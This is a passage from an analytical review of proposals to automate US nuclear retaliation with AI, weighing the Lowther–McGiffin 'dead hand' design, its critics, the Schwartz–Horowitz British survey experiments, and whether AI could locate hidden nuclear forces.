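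Lowther and McGiffin saw three other ways to deal with this, all with serious drawbacks. The United States could build a force able to absorb a surprise attack, for example by putting its new land-based missiles on roads and railways instead of in silos. That would overturn a modernization plan already expected to cost $494 billion over ten years, and it would mean accepting that many Americans, and perhaps the country's leaders, would die before anyone chose a response. Horowitz told Field (2019), in *Strangelove redux*, that a country with a secure second strike can probably tolerate some loss of warning time. Lowther and McGiffin object to relying on a second strike because the country would already have suffered a first.

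Their objection is weaker than it sounds, because automated retaliation would not save those people either. Missiles fired in reply do not stop warheads already in flight. Automation saves lives only if it deters an attack that a survivable force would not have deterred.

The second course was pre-emption, in which the president would strike first if American intelligence saw signs that an enemy was about to attack. Lowther and McGiffin called this contrary to American values but thought it might be better than the destruction of American society. The president would have to start a nuclear war on weaker evidence than under launch on warning, because the enemy would not yet have launched any missiles.

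The United States could also put its adversaries under the same time pressure by placing intermediate-range missiles near their borders or nuclear cruise missiles on ships and submarines. Both sides might then find the situation intolerable and negotiate. Lowther and McGiffin believe this is how the United States and the Soviet Union came to ban their intermediate-range land-based missiles in 1987. They admit that if one power, possibly China, refused to negotiate, a race for first-strike weapons would follow.

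They offered the AI-based system as a fourth option, and more tentatively than their title suggests. They wrote that AI might ease the problem of shrinking time to respond "to a small degree," that its failures are numerous, and that experts' warnings about losing control of it deserve attention. They mainly wanted Washington to address the problem, whichever option it chose.

### A president's decisions, stored in advance

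Five years later, in War on the Rocks' *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, Lowther and McGiffin explained how the system might work. Soon after an election, the new president would review a comprehensive set of possible attacks with advisers and choose a response to each, which staff would enter into the system. This would let the president decide in peacetime, with time to ask questions. They noted that presidents do not currently take part in the exercises in which military staff rehearse a nuclear attack, so a president would make the decision for the first time during a real attack.

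The system would have two modes. In manual mode, it would process warning data faster than today's equipment. Once officers had brought the president into a conference, it would display the stored response that best fitted the attack, but the president would still decide. In automatic mode, the system would detect the incoming weapons, match the attack to the closest stored response and authorize that response. A president in a nuclear crisis could switch from manual to automatic and tell the adversary, hoping it would back off.

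To guard against error, several algorithms of different design would perform each task that used AI, such as judging whether a hot spot in an infrared image was a missile. The result would go forward only if they all agreed, and any disagreement would bring in a human. Lowther and McGiffin compared the algorithms to slices of Swiss cheese, whose holes are unlikely to line up. They oppose using artificial general intelligence, a system with broad human-like abilities, and say their design gives AI no authority to decide. They modeled it on control software that the Naval Postgraduate School developed for uncrewed ships, which uses AI to interpret sensors but takes its main decisions from plans people have written.

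This fairly describes where the choice of targets comes from. In automatic mode, though, nobody decides on the day whether an attack is happening or whether the stored response still makes sense. The system therefore meets the definition of automated retaliation used from the start as soon as the president turns the switch.

### How much time it would save

If a submarine-launched missile is 15 minutes away, the president and staff have about seven minutes to confirm the attack, confer and choose a response. Automatic mode would eliminate the time spent conferring and choosing, but it would still have to wait for radar to confirm what the satellites detected, unless its designers gave up that check. Lowther and McGiffin cite the check as a model of good design.

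Even an instant order could not save a silo missile six minutes before impact, because the missile needs about seven minutes after the order to climb clear of an attack. In practice, a missile travelling at five times the speed of sound covers only about 550 kilometres in six minutes, so one fired from a ship in the Atlantic could reach Washington but not the silos of the northern plains. Such a missile is a weapon for killing the president, and a faster response is not the only answer to that threat. A slower dead hand, which waits for nuclear explosions, could still order the submarines to fire, because they do not have to launch before the warheads land. As Field pointed out, the American system would not necessarily wait for a detonation, so it would have a better chance of saving the silo missiles.

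Cruise missiles pose a different problem. Better software may pick out a faint track in cluttered radar data, but it cannot respond to a missile that no sensor has detected.

Requiring all the algorithms to agree also takes time. Suppose three algorithms each recognize 95% of real attacks and their mistakes are independent. All three would recognize about 86% of attacks, and the other 14% would go to a human. These would tend to be the confusing attacks, such as a small salvo or one from an unexpected direction, and several minutes would have passed before the human started. If the algorithms had learned from the same simulated attacks, they would disagree less often, but they would also be more likely to make the same mistakes.

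Manual mode has a stronger case. Hays suggests that AI could make warning data clearer, which would leave more time for human judgement in a longer conference with more people. The United States already has prepared strike options and a planning process that adapts them to a crisis, so the main change in manual mode is that the president would have studied the options beforehand. A president could do that without new software by attending the exercises. Showing frightened people a choice labelled as their own also carries some danger, because they may accept it without asking what has changed since they made it.

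### An attack that fits no scenario

The automatic mode responds with the "closest" stored option, but Lowther and McGiffin don't say how closely an attack must match it. A president might have stored responses to a large Russian attack on the silos, a Chinese strike on Guam and a single North Korean missile aimed at a city. Sensors then report two missiles heading for Alaska from an unidentified submarine. The North Korean case is the closest match by number of missiles, but the Russian or Chinese one may be closer by type of launcher. Whoever wrote the matching rule would have decided which country the United States would bomb, perhaps years earlier and without thinking of Alaska.

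The designers could have the system call in a human when an attack fits no category well, as it does when its algorithms disagree. This would be safer, but an enemy could then avoid automatic retaliation by attacking in an unusual way. An enemy that learned the categories might also disguise a serious attack as a minor one to draw the mildest response. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues more generally that AI trusted with nuclear decisions would have to withstand opponents who manipulate its inputs, which has proved very hard.

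Probably no one could write a comprehensive set of scenarios. According to the Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, no current model or simulation captures the whole command system in a real crisis. Lowther and McGiffin weakened their own case in 2019 when they warned that American policymakers should expect adversaries to act unpredictably. They cited Russia's seizure of Crimea, which the intelligence agencies had failed to foresee.

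Political events matter as much as the pattern of missiles in choosing a response. A stored response cannot take into account a ceasefire agreed an hour earlier, or a call from a Russian general saying that a crew fired without orders. A president might misjudge such news too, but would hear it before deciding.

### Reiner and Wehsener's reply

Reiner and Wehsener (2019) answered the original proposal within three months in *The Real Value of Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command and Control*. Both worked at Technology for Global Security, a think tank, and Philip Reiner had been a Pentagon and White House official. They agreed that the American command system had gaps, that rivals were probably adding AI to theirs, and that the United States had to respond. But they denied that the response had to be a dead hand, and complained that a call for an "automated strategic response system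 based on artificial intelligence" was too vague to assess.

Reiner and Wehsener asked which parts of the command system would benefit from deep learning, the method behind most recent AI, in which software learns patterns from large amounts of data. Estimates of the number of component systems ranged from 107 to 240. They identified 99 from public sources and, after interviewing specialists, judged about 39% of those to be plausible candidates. The same share of the highest estimate would be more than 93 systems. The candidates they named handle signal processing and voice and data communications, for example in submarine radio rooms, and none of them decides whether to launch. The designers they spoke to did not tell them of any plan to use deep learning in these systems.

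Even these modest uses worried Reiner and Wehsener, because errors can accumulate as one system passes its results to the next. If a report passes through 20 systems and each is right 99.9% of the time, the report will be wrong about once in 50 times. They asked whether testing could find such faults before a crisis. They also asked whether the rule that two independent kinds of sensor must confirm an attack would still work if both relied on similar software.

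The later design addresses some of the critics' objections by specifying what the AI would do, confining it to narrow tasks and adding a check for disagreement. It does not address their main objection, that AI can improve warning and communications without any authority to launch. Advocates of the automatic mode need a reason beyond speed to remove the human, and deterrence theory offers one.

### Threats that nobody can take back

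A country's threat to retaliate may not deter an attack if retaliating would leave the country worse off. Suppose an enemy destroys most of the country's missiles but spares its cities. The president could still fire missiles from the remaining submarines, but that would not undo the damage and would probably lead the enemy to destroy the cities too. An enemy that expects the president to see this may risk the attack.

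Schelling compared such contests to the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window wins, because the other driver then knows that the first can no longer swerve. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, apply this to automation. A threat that would be irrational to carry out becomes believable if the person who made it no longer has a choice. Other ways of making a nuclear threat believable, such as staking a leader's reputation on it or giving launch authority to junior officers, still leave a person who might refuse at the last moment. They quote the political scientist Dan Reiter's remark that a computer "is untroubled if an action is genocidal or suicidal."

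A hypothetical example shows how even a small chance of automated retaliation could deter an attack. An attacker would gain 10 if its strike went unanswered and lose 100 if the victim retaliated. It expects to gain on average only if it thinks the chance of retaliation is below one in eleven, or about 9%. If it thinks there is a 5% chance that the victim's leaders would survive and choose to fire, it attacks. If it then learns of an automated system, and thinks there is a 10% chance that the system is switched on and certain to work, its estimate of the overall chance of retaliation rises to 14.5% and it no longer expects to gain from attacking.

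The attacker in this example did not have to be sure that the system existed. But if the attacker had already put the chance of retaliation at 90%, it would never have considered attacking, and automation would have added only a risk of accidents. The commitment argument is therefore strongest for threats that people doubt. Most governments believe that a nuclear power would answer a large nuclear attack if it could, but they have more reason to doubt that it would start a nuclear war over a neighbour's territory.

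For the system to deter an attack, three conditions must hold even when the threat is in doubt. First, the opponent has to know that the system exists. In Stanley Kubrick's satire *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviet Union builds a doomsday machine but fails to tell anyone in time. Second, the opponent has to believe that the system is switched on. Third, the opponent has to be able to avoid triggering the system, since it has no reason to hold back if the system may fire anyway. A government can help by announcing exactly what would trigger a launch, but the opponent then also learns how far it can go without triggering one.

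Lowther and McGiffin's switch only partly meets these conditions. The president would announce that the system was on but could later turn it off, and an adversary might keep up the pressure hoping for that. A system that nobody could turn off would be a firmer commitment, but it would also leave no way to stop a launch that everyone knew was a mistake.

### Bluffing and verification

Claiming to have an automated system is cheaper and safer than having one. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), Schwartz and Horowitz observe that this gives states a reason to bluff, because a successful bluff brings the benefits of automation without the risk of an accident. Opponents may not believe the claim, because they know about this incentive and know that leaders dislike giving up control over a decision as grave as nuclear retaliation.

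It is hard for a state to prove that it has automated retaliation. It could show its opponent the source code, but the opponent might find a weakness in it. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, judged that verifying limits on AI in nuclear systems would be daunting even with highly intrusive inspections. He was writing about states that promise not to use AI, but a state that wants to show it has used AI faces much the same problem. Inspectors would have to establish what the software does and whether it is connected to the missiles, and they could not establish that the state would leave the system's switch in the same position after they left.

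Schwartz and Horowitz think opponents might still take such claims seriously. Recent progress in AI makes it easy to believe that a state could build the system. An autocrat known to distrust the army, or a leader losing a war, might seem desperate enough to turn it on. A government could stage a test or announce the system in public, where being caught in a lie would make its later threats less credible. Spies and intercepted messages might provide some confirmation. As in the numerical example, a moderate probability that the claim is true could be enough. But the same uncertainty could also lead an opponent to dismiss a real system as a bluff.

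### The survey experiments

No state has openly used an automated launch system to threaten another, so Schwartz and Horowitz tested the commitment argument with surveys in Britain. They asked respondents to imagine that it was 2030, the war in Ukraine had ended in 2025, Vladimir Putin still led Russia, and Russia had invaded Estonia, a NATO member that Britain is bound by treaty to help defend.

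In *Out of the Loop*, an earlier version of the study (Schwartz and Horowitz 2025), all respondents first read an ambiguous warning in which Putin told NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces in Estonia, without mentioning nuclear weapons. They then read a version with an explicit threat that if NATO crossed this line, Russia would immediately launch at least one nuclear weapon at military or civilian targets in Britain and other European countries.

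The explicit threat came in two forms. In one, Putin would make the final decision, and British and American intelligence agencies confirmed that he had given the order to his forces. In the other, a computer would make the final decision. Russian AI would launch automatically if early-warning systems detected a NATO missile launch or the deployment of strike aircraft, and the agencies confirmed that the system was on.

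The researchers measured credibility by asking respondents for the percentage chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line. They measured whether the threat worked by asking how strongly respondents would support or oppose British participation in crossing it. They ran the experiment three times. The table compares the automated threat with the explicit threat under human control.

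| | First public study | Second public study | Members of Parliament |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sample** | 800 people, September 2023 | About 1,060 people, February 2024 | 117 MPs, October 2024 |
| **Expected chance that Russia would carry out the threat** | 12.3 percentage points higher | Significantly higher | No significant difference (39.1% against 38.5%) |
| **Willingness to back down** | Higher: 20% strongly opposed crossing the line, against 10.9% | No significant difference | Higher: support for crossing the line about 9 points lower |
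| **Expected chance of an accidental launch** | Over 13 points higher | Significantly higher | No significant difference (28.2% against 26.3%) |

In the first study, each person read only one of the two explicit threats. Automation made the threat more believable and people more reluctant to defy it, although 42% to 47% still supported defiance. Schwartz and Horowitz's *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* describes a public sample of over 1,000 and puts the difference in credibility at more than 13 points. That sample size matches the second study's.

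For the second study, the researchers removed the sentences about who would make the final decision, because a real system might include an override. People still found the automated threat more credible. Its effect on willingness to back down was in the same direction but no longer statistically significant. The first result may have depended on telling people bluntly that Putin could not stop the computer. If so, a system with an override would do less to make an opponent back down.

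The survey of MPs used the milder wording and, because the sample was small, showed every MP both threats in random order. The difference of 9 percentage points amounts to about ten of the 117 MPs. The average shift was only 0.18 points on the full seven-point scale. Oddly, MPs became more willing to back down without finding the threat more believable, although in theory a threat works because it is believed.

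Schwartz and Horowitz suggest two explanations. MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when a computer was in charge, since nobody can bargain with it, and may have preferred to avoid the worst outcome. Or they may have thought that an unprecedented machine would give them a better excuse to offer voters. The researchers tested neither explanation. If the second is right, automation influenced the MPs by giving them a pretext, which would do little to deter a government that had already decided to attack.

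Schwartz and Horowitz also tested whether the threats would provoke a backlash. In the first public study, people saw Russia as more dangerous after an explicit nuclear threat, automated or not, than after the ambiguous warning. They were also more likely to want a significant rise in defence spending and less likely to want Britain to give up its nuclear weapons. Automation did not add significantly to any of these effects, possibly because an explicit nuclear threat had already alarmed people so much that there was little room for more. The survey of MPs did not include these questions. Schwartz and Horowitz note that the threatening state benefits from the threat at once, while a backlash of this kind hurts it only later, when the new weapons arrive.

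These experiments test coercion for gain, not deterrence of a first strike. In the scenario, the aggressor has the machine, a conventional defence of the victim by its allies would trigger it, and respondents' answers show whether those allies would give in. Lowther and McGiffin want a machine that would retaliate for a nuclear attack on the United States. That threat is much more credible even without automation, so automation would add less. The respondents were also told that the system was real, whereas an actual government would have to judge that from an adversary's claims and its own intelligence.

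The results give other states another reason to worry about such machines. A system built to respond to a nuclear attack could respond to a border crossing instead if its owner changed the triggers, and outsiders could not see the change. Schwartz and Horowitz advise NATO countries not to automate, and suggest an agreement against automated launch. For nuclear-armed states, they think the surest protection is a stronger second-strike force, which is one of the options Lowther and McGiffin left open.

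## The case that nuclear powers neither need automation nor would choose it

The argument that fear pushes states to automate and the argument for an American dead hand both assume that a nuclear power may soon be unable to count on retaliating by ordinary means. Other analysts reject this assumption. They think second-strike forces will survive AI, which would leave states with no need to automate. They also think leaders would keep the launch decision for themselves even if those forces were in danger.

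### Three ways to defeat a second strike

Winter-Levy and Lalwani (2025) defended the first claim in *Could AI Change Nuclear Deterrence* and developed it in a long podcast interview with the non-profit 80,000 Hours. Sam Winter-Levy studies AI and security at the Carnegie Endowment, and Nikita Lalwani worked on technology policy at the White House. They see three ways a state could defeat an opponent's second strike.

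An attacker could destroy a rival's whole nuclear arsenal at once, in what strategists call a "splendid first strike." AI would help mainly by narrowing the area in which each mobile launcher might be. In most published models, the attacker then bombards that area with nuclear warheads, so it needs fewer warheads per launcher if the area is smaller. Winter-Levy and Lalwani expect the defender to keep up by hiding its weapons better, often with simple means such as nets over roads.

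The second way is to disable the opponent's command system, so that its surviving weapons receive no orders. Some Chinese, Russian and American command bunkers lie at least 700 metres down in solid rock, where they could survive a direct nuclear hit. AI adds little against these bunkers, because the attacker can already locate them but cannot destroy them. Winter-Levy considers cyberattack a more plausible route, and the hardest one to assess. The attacker would need lasting access to the network and could not test its malware on it beforehand. A victim that discovered the intrusion might mistake it for the start of a nuclear attack.

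Winter-Levy and Lalwani argue that even a successful attack on the command system might not prevent retaliation, citing Britain's letters of last resort and the Soviet Perimeter system. Perimeter is an awkward example for the claim that states don't need automation, because it is itself a dead hand. The British letters are better support, since they rely on written instructions to a submarine captain.

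The third way is missile defence. A defender would have to track perhaps hundreds of objects moving at 20 times the speed of sound and hit them all within half an hour. Decoys usually cost less than the interceptors needed to stop them. AI might learn to tell decoys from warheads, but rivals hide the data it would need, or falsify it during their missile tests. Winter-Levy mentioned an American project that might cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and could perhaps stop North Korea's long-range missiles, but not Russia's. A state facing a perfect missile defence could still send an underwater drone into a harbour.

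Each of these obstacles is formidable by itself, but an attacker would combine the three methods, so judging them one at a time somewhat understates the danger. Defences that fail against hundreds of missiles may cope with the few left after a first strike. If five missiles survive and the defence has an 80% chance of stopping each, there is about a one-in-three chance that none gets through. Winter-Levy made a similar point about cyberattacks, which could delay the victim's orders while the attacker finds more of the victim's weapons.

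### Why an attacker needs near-certainty

An attacker with a one-in-three chance of escaping retaliation has a two-in-three chance of losing at least one city. Winter-Levy and Lalwani argue that no government would attack on such odds, and that acceptable odds are extremely hard to reach. If a rival has a 99% chance of destroying each of the 100 truck-mounted missiles in the earlier example, and the outcomes are independent, its chance of destroying all 100 is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. To have a 90% chance of destroying them all, it would need to be about 99.9% sure of destroying each one. It would also have to strike them all at nearly the same moment, along with every silo and submarine. Winter-Levy says one submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads.

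In practice the outcomes would not be independent. A new kind of camouflage that fools the attacker's software in one valley will probably fool it in the next. Because such errors are linked, the chance of destroying every missile is higher than calculated, but a failed strike could leave dozens intact.

Winter-Levy acknowledged that the need for near-certainty is disputed. Most academic strategists think that an attacker gains nothing meaningful by destroying 90% of a large arsenal, because the remaining 10% would still devastate the attacker. Supporters of "damage limitation," which has long shaped American policy, see a great difference between losing two cities and losing twenty.

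The disagreement between the two schools matters most in a crisis. In peacetime, a government that expects to lose two cities if it attacks and none if it waits does not attack. If it believes nuclear war is about to begin, it may expect to lose two cities by striking first and twenty by waiting. By Ellsberg's comparison, it could then prefer to strike first even if it could not destroy every enemy weapon. The near-certainty argument is therefore more convincing about an attack out of the blue than about a strike by a leader who expects nuclear war.

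### Whether a president would believe the machine

Lalwani asked listeners to imagine telling the president that an AI system had located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. The president would have to believe that the system had identified every decoy and deception, which nobody could test without attacking. Lalwani cited Edward Geist of RAND, who has written that AI may help militaries deceive each other as much as it helps them see. A convinced president would then have to fire hundreds or thousands of nuclear weapons based on that belief. Winter-Levy noted that the United States did not use its early nuclear monopoly to attack the Soviet Union, partly because its leaders thought the public would not tolerate it.

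These doubts are a good reason to expect restraint from the attacker, but they do less to reassure a state that fears an attack, because it cannot see them. Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that states may take dangerous steps even if they overrate AI. A government that thinks a rival can intercept its radio messages might let launcher crews fire on their own authority so that it can send fewer messages. One that thinks a rival can penetrate its command network might cut the number of steps needed to launch. Both changes make accidents more likely, especially, they think, in countries with less money and experience, such as India and Pakistan. They are confident that deterrence will survive, but much less confident that it will be safe.

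### The exception for very fast progress

Their confidence also depends on how quickly threatened states can adapt. Winter-Levy compares this with how quickly AI progress turns into military advantage. For most of the nuclear age, states have kept up with new military technology. They might not if AI systems went from below human ability to far above it in weeks or months, and one side's forces would then be temporarily exposed to the other's.

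Some advances, such as filling the ocean with sensors or building a huge missile defence, would take years, and a rival would see the work from satellites or ships. If a state instead applied better software to intelligence it already collected, there would be no outward sign. Its rival might stay exposed without knowing it, or might suspect a breakthrough that had not occurred.

Winter-Levy expects some obstacles to remain even then. A military would still have to test the new capability, rewrite its plans and rehearse an attack with thousands of steps, and leaders would have to decide to take the risk. He adds that nobody can know how long these obstacles would last. Lalwani thinks governments should take the possibility seriously even if they consider it unlikely. This is a large exception, because a state that fears a sudden breakthrough has to prepare before it happens, and one way to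 prepare is to build a launch system that needs no human order.

### Why leaders would keep the decision

The second claim is that nuclear powers would not choose automation. Horowitz predicts that insecure states will take more risks with AI, but he has also collected reasons why they might not. Militaries want weapons that work, and an algorithm trained on simulated nuclear attacks might fail even if nobody tampered with it. They test new systems strictly, and the difficulty of validating AI already slows its adoption in the American forces. They also want full control over weapons of mass destruction. Leaders avoid limiting their options in a conflict because they want to decide for themselves how far it escalates. Horowitz concludes that a military that fears decapitation might consider fully automated warning in theory but is less likely to adopt it in practice.

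These reasons are strongest in peacetime and in a military that can wait for test results. Schwartz and Horowitz also think that most leaders would not automate nuclear use. They make exceptions for governments that fear decapitation or a rapid conventional defeat, and for a government that is already losing a war, whose leader might want to be unable to back down so that its nuclear threats are believed.

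Peter W. Singer, a writer on war and technology, argues in AI Frontiers that politicians are too confident in their own judgement to let a machine pick a Supreme Court justice, let alone start a nuclear war. An elected leader who proposed automating that decision would also face a distrustful public. By Singer's figure, only 3% think people should trust information from AI "almost all of the time." He argues that authoritarian leaders guard their power even more closely. In China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who also leads the Communist Party, has the authority to launch nuclear weapons.

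Singer adds that militaries have little use for AI in this role. In the first four weeks of the 2026 war with Iran, American forces struck more than 10,000 targets, many of them moving or hidden, and AI helped sort through them. Nuclear planners, by contrast, mostly choose large targets in advance. He also cites a study of more than 9,000 Chinese military requests for AI proposals, none of which concerned nuclear decisions. This is weaker evidence than it seems, since a government would be unlikely to advertise such a project.

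The larger problem is that Singer's argument applies better to starting a nuclear war than to retaliating. A leader who installs a dead hand gives up only a choice he expects to be unable to make, because he will be dead or cut off. Someone who guards his power jealously might want his orders carried out after his death. A reader commenting on the article raised a similar doubt and cited Perimeter as a precedent for automating the second strike.

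### Why Russia may want what the United States does not

Two former American officials suggest that the need for automation differs by country. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, a podcast episode from March 2026, Chris McGuire, once the State Department's lead expert on nuclear arms control with Russia, said that only Russia has an automated system. He thinks Russia built it because its leaders do not trust their people to fire the weapons when ordered, not for strategic advantage. The United States, he said, trusts its crews, trains them for that moment and has planned in detail for the loss of its leaders. In his view, removing the human would therefore add a large risk for very little benefit, since it would spare the president only "a very stressful few minutes."

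Pranay Vaddi, who ran arms control policy at the National Security Council, stressed that using nuclear weapons is a political decision. A president has to judge whether an enemy will surrender or fight on, and what will follow in both countries. If the decision were only a calculation, he said, the United States could have given its war plan to a computer long ago, without any AI. The fact that it did not is evidence that its restraint has not depended on technical limits.

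McGuire rejects automation even though he is "profoundly worried" about missile submarines and thinks planners cannot count on their staying hidden over the next five to ten years. Vaddi thinks transparent oceans are not close, but that even a 10% rise in the risk to submarines might change how the United States deploys its weapons. McGuire's case against an American dead hand depends on successors and backup communications, so it would weaken if a rival could track the successors too.

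If his explanation is right and Moscow automated because it distrusted its officers, better American targeting did not cause the decision and American reassurance would not reverse it. Schwartz and Horowitz instead attribute the Soviet system to fear of decapitation. The two motives are compatible. A leader can punish disobedience only while he is alive, so he has most reason to doubt that his officers would obey his orders after an attack had killed him.

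### Autocrats who distrust their officers

Distrust of this kind weakens part of Singer's argument, because the wish for control that makes an autocrat refuse to share a decision with an AI adviser could also lead him to prefer software to a crew. Horowitz describes how autocrats protect themselves from coups by promoting officers for loyalty and limiting how much they depend on soldiers. Such a ruler might at first dislike AI because delegating to a machine looks like giving up power, but a machine that replaced several of the officers between him and the missiles would concentrate power in his hands.

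Automation would also bring a danger for autocrats. Many keep several rival armed forces so that no one commander can seize power, and Horowitz notes that AI-run forces would work against this practice. Torges (2026) explains why in *Single points of failure in military AI command*. Human soldiers can in rare cases refuse an illegal or mad order. If machines replace them, a single hacker or insider who takes over the top of the system could control a decisive share of the force. Torges expects commanders to welcome safeguards that prove an order is genuine, because these protect their control, but to resist any rule requiring a second person's agreement, because it limits them.

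An autocrat might build an automated system that is well guarded against impostors but has no check on his own mistakes. Or he might reject automation because the system would obey any palace rival who obtained the codes. Theory alone does not settle which he would choose, so personal rule does not guarantee human control over retaliation.

### Drifting into dependence

A state could also lose much of the human judgement in its nuclear decisions without anyone choosing to delegate them to machines. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) notes that American early-warning systems already use partly automated tools to detect and track possible launches, and that AI could change how the command system processes, verifies and presents the data. In 2020, the Arms Control Association's *'Skynet' Revisited* described the Pentagon's plans as building blocks for a highly automated command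 system, though one very different from the rogue computers in films.

A military could drift into automation in steps. It might first buy software that flags possible launches, later let it discard alarms that look false, and then let it rank the president's options. Each step would save time and leave the president formally in charge. Meanwhile, the officers who once did this work by hand would retire. In a real attack, the president would have a few minutes to look at one assessment and the option at the top of a list. Singer believes that leaders would not follow a machine against their own judgement, but he also warns that people short of time tend to stick with the first ideas they hear. The software would supply those ideas before the president had formed a judgement.

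Officials who insist that a human make the decision often favour using AI in the steps before and after it. McGuire called the slogan "no AI in NC3" profoundly wrong, because he expects AI to improve warning and detection greatly. Vaddi could imagine AI advising that some targets no longer need to be hit. He also described a possible future, perhaps 30 years away, in which a president approves one general option and autonomous weapons already near the enemy carry it out without further approval for each strike. As the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* points out, governments have not agreed on definitions or means of accountability for keeping a human in the loop, so all of this could happen under existing pledges.

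This kind of drift still differs from automated retaliation. The president can refuse the advice, and it doesn't help a state that fears decapitation, because advice is useless once the president has been killed. Convenience is also enough to cause the drift, even without fear. The drift objection therefore weakens the claim that leaders will stay in control more than it supports the claim that AI targeting will make them give up control.

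### Cheaper ways to protect retaliation

A state that fears a first strike has ways other than automation to restore confidence in its second strike. Winter-Levy and Lalwani stress that many of them are low-tech, so a state can use them without matching its rival's AI.

| Response | How it helps | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| **More launchers** | The attacker has to find and hit more targets. | They are expensive and take years to build, and the rival may respond with more weapons. |
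| **More mobility** | A launcher could be anywhere in a wider area by the time a warhead arrives. | Faster driving causes accidents, and the public may object to missiles on its roads. |
| **Decoys and nets** | The attacker wastes weapons on false targets and trusts its own sensors less. | They stop working if the rival's software learns to tell them from real launchers. |
| **Submarines** | The ocean is vast and hard to search, and a navy can guard the waters near its own coast. | They cost a great deal and are hard to reach by radio. |
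| **Hardened communications** | Orders can travel by another route, through deep bunkers, aircraft, or links that use different frequencies and software. | They carry no order if nobody with authority survives. |

Small changes can have large effects. A launcher that drives 50% faster can be anywhere within a circle of 2.25 times the area, although roads limit where it can go. Decoys may help even more. Suppose the rival can strike 95 places at once, which would leave the state with five of its 100 launchers. If the state adds 100 decoys that the rival cannot tell from real launchers, the same attack destroys about 47 launchers on average and leaves 53.

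Such measures also reduce what a state can gain from automation. The insecure state in the earlier example would accept a false-launch risk of up to 0.8% a year. If decoys and submarines first cut its yearly risk of attack from 1% to 0.2%, automation could remove at most the remaining 0.2 points, and any system with a false-launch risk above 0.2% a year would make the state less safe.

The main advantage of these responses over automation is that they carry less risk. A dead hand might well cost less than a single submarine, and a poor state may consider that before the risks. These responses can also feed an arms race, as Winter-Levy concedes, because a rival sees more launchers and warheads and has to guess what they are for. Most of them protect weapons rather than leaders, so against decapitation a state has to rely on hardened communications and a clear line of succession, or on orders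 prepared in advance for human commanders.

### Where the three views part

Much of the disagreement is about how vulnerable nuclear forces are. Winter-Levy and Lalwani think an attacker will always have too much doubt to strike first, unless AI advances faster than the attacker's rivals can adapt. Lowther and McGiffin worry less about hidden missiles being found than about a president having no time to act. Those who expect fear to drive automation need only show that leaders will lose confidence in their forces, justifiably or not.

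The three camps also expect different behaviour from a state that fears a disarming strike. It might hide its weapons better, plan to launch sooner or hand the decision to a machine, and all three are consistent with theory. How governments responded to this fear in the past and what they are buying now are better evidence than any model of their motives.

Whether automating retaliation is worth the risk depends on how often the system would fail. Lowther and McGiffin hope that several algorithms checking each other can keep errors rare. Horowitz doubts that a military could ever validate such a system well enough to trust it. A frightened government may accept an error rate that all three would call reckless.

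They differ on whether agreements can change the incentives. Singer considers a ban on AI launch decisions mostly symbolic because it forbids what leaders would not do anyway. He would rather limit hypersonic weapons. Horowitz sees value in a pledge of human control but expects the states most afraid of decapitation to be the least willing to sign. An agreement not to hunt each other's submarines would address the fear more directly. Vaddi can imagine one in calmer times, but he doubts the United States would give up the ability to hunt submarines, since its war plans call for attacking an enemy's nuclear forces.

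## Whether AI can find and destroy hidden nuclear forces

Military planners protect nuclear weapons by hardening them, hiding them, or building so many that an attacker cannot destroy them all. The American political scientists Lieber and Press (2017) argued that computers have made missiles more accurate, which undermines hardening, and improved sensors, which undermines hiding, while arms cuts since the Cold War have left fewer weapons to destroy. They listed AI among the technologies that would push this trend further. AI would matter most against submarines, but the evidence that they have become vulnerable is poor. The evidence is good for silos, where AI matters least.

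### Silos

A silo cannot move, so it survives an attack only if the warheads fail or land too far away. Lieber and Press estimated the chance that a single American warhead would destroy a silo built to withstand 3,000 pounds per square inch of pressure.

| Warhead launched from | 1985 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| **Land** | 54% | 74% |
| **Submarine** | 9% | 80% |

The land-based missile and warhead were the same model in both years, and only the guidance had improved. The 2017 figure for submarines is based on the larger of two available warheads. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, a Belfer Center policy brief by the same researchers, puts that figure at about 90%.

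An attacker can also aim two warheads at each silo. Dust from the first explosion would once have endangered the second warhead, but Lieber and Press argue that better accuracy makes this problem avoidable. If each warhead has an 80% chance of success and failures are independent, a pair destroys the silo 96% of the time. Against 200 silos, 400 warheads would leave about eight intact. If each warhead had a 90% chance, they would leave about two.

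Accurate warheads gave states with silos a reason to adopt launch on warning long before anyone worried about machine learning. Those states would still have that reason even if AI never found a submarine.

### Mobile launchers

The best-known attempt to hunt mobile launchers, against Iraq's Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War, went badly. The American-led coalition flew about 1,500 strikes against the launchers in 43 days, according to *Artificial Intelligence, the Final Piece to the Counterforce Puzzle?* (Loss, 2019). Aircrews reported destroying about 80 launchers and special forces claimed about 20 more, but the official postwar survey could not confirm that aircraft had destroyed any. Most of what the aircraft hit seems to have been decoys, or vehicles such as tanker trucks that looked like launchers on infrared and radar. Before the 2003 invasion, 15 American agencies and commands mapped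 the roads and hiding places that launchers might use, but no Scuds appeared, so the preparation was never tested.

Sensors have improved much since 1991. Lieber and Press modelled a search for North Korean launchers and found that 20 radar satellites could cover at least 90% of the country's roads, with up to 50 passes a day. Eight radar drones, four of them inside North Korean airspace, could watch about 97% of the roads continuously.

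If satellites passed over 50 times a day at even intervals, a truck driving at 40 kilometres an hour could travel 19 kilometres in the 29 minutes between passes. The satellites alone would therefore keep losing the truck, so the search depends on the drones. The drones might survive over North Korea, which has an antiquated air force, but Russia is about 140 times larger and China about 80 times larger, and both have modern air defences.

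Loss also objected that software may fail to recognize a launcher even in a photograph that shows one. Software learns from examples, and there are far fewer pictures of launchers than of other trucks. A program can therefore score well in training by almost never reporting a launcher. If its designers add artificial pictures of launchers to correct this, it may start mistaking similar-looking ordinary trucks for launchers.

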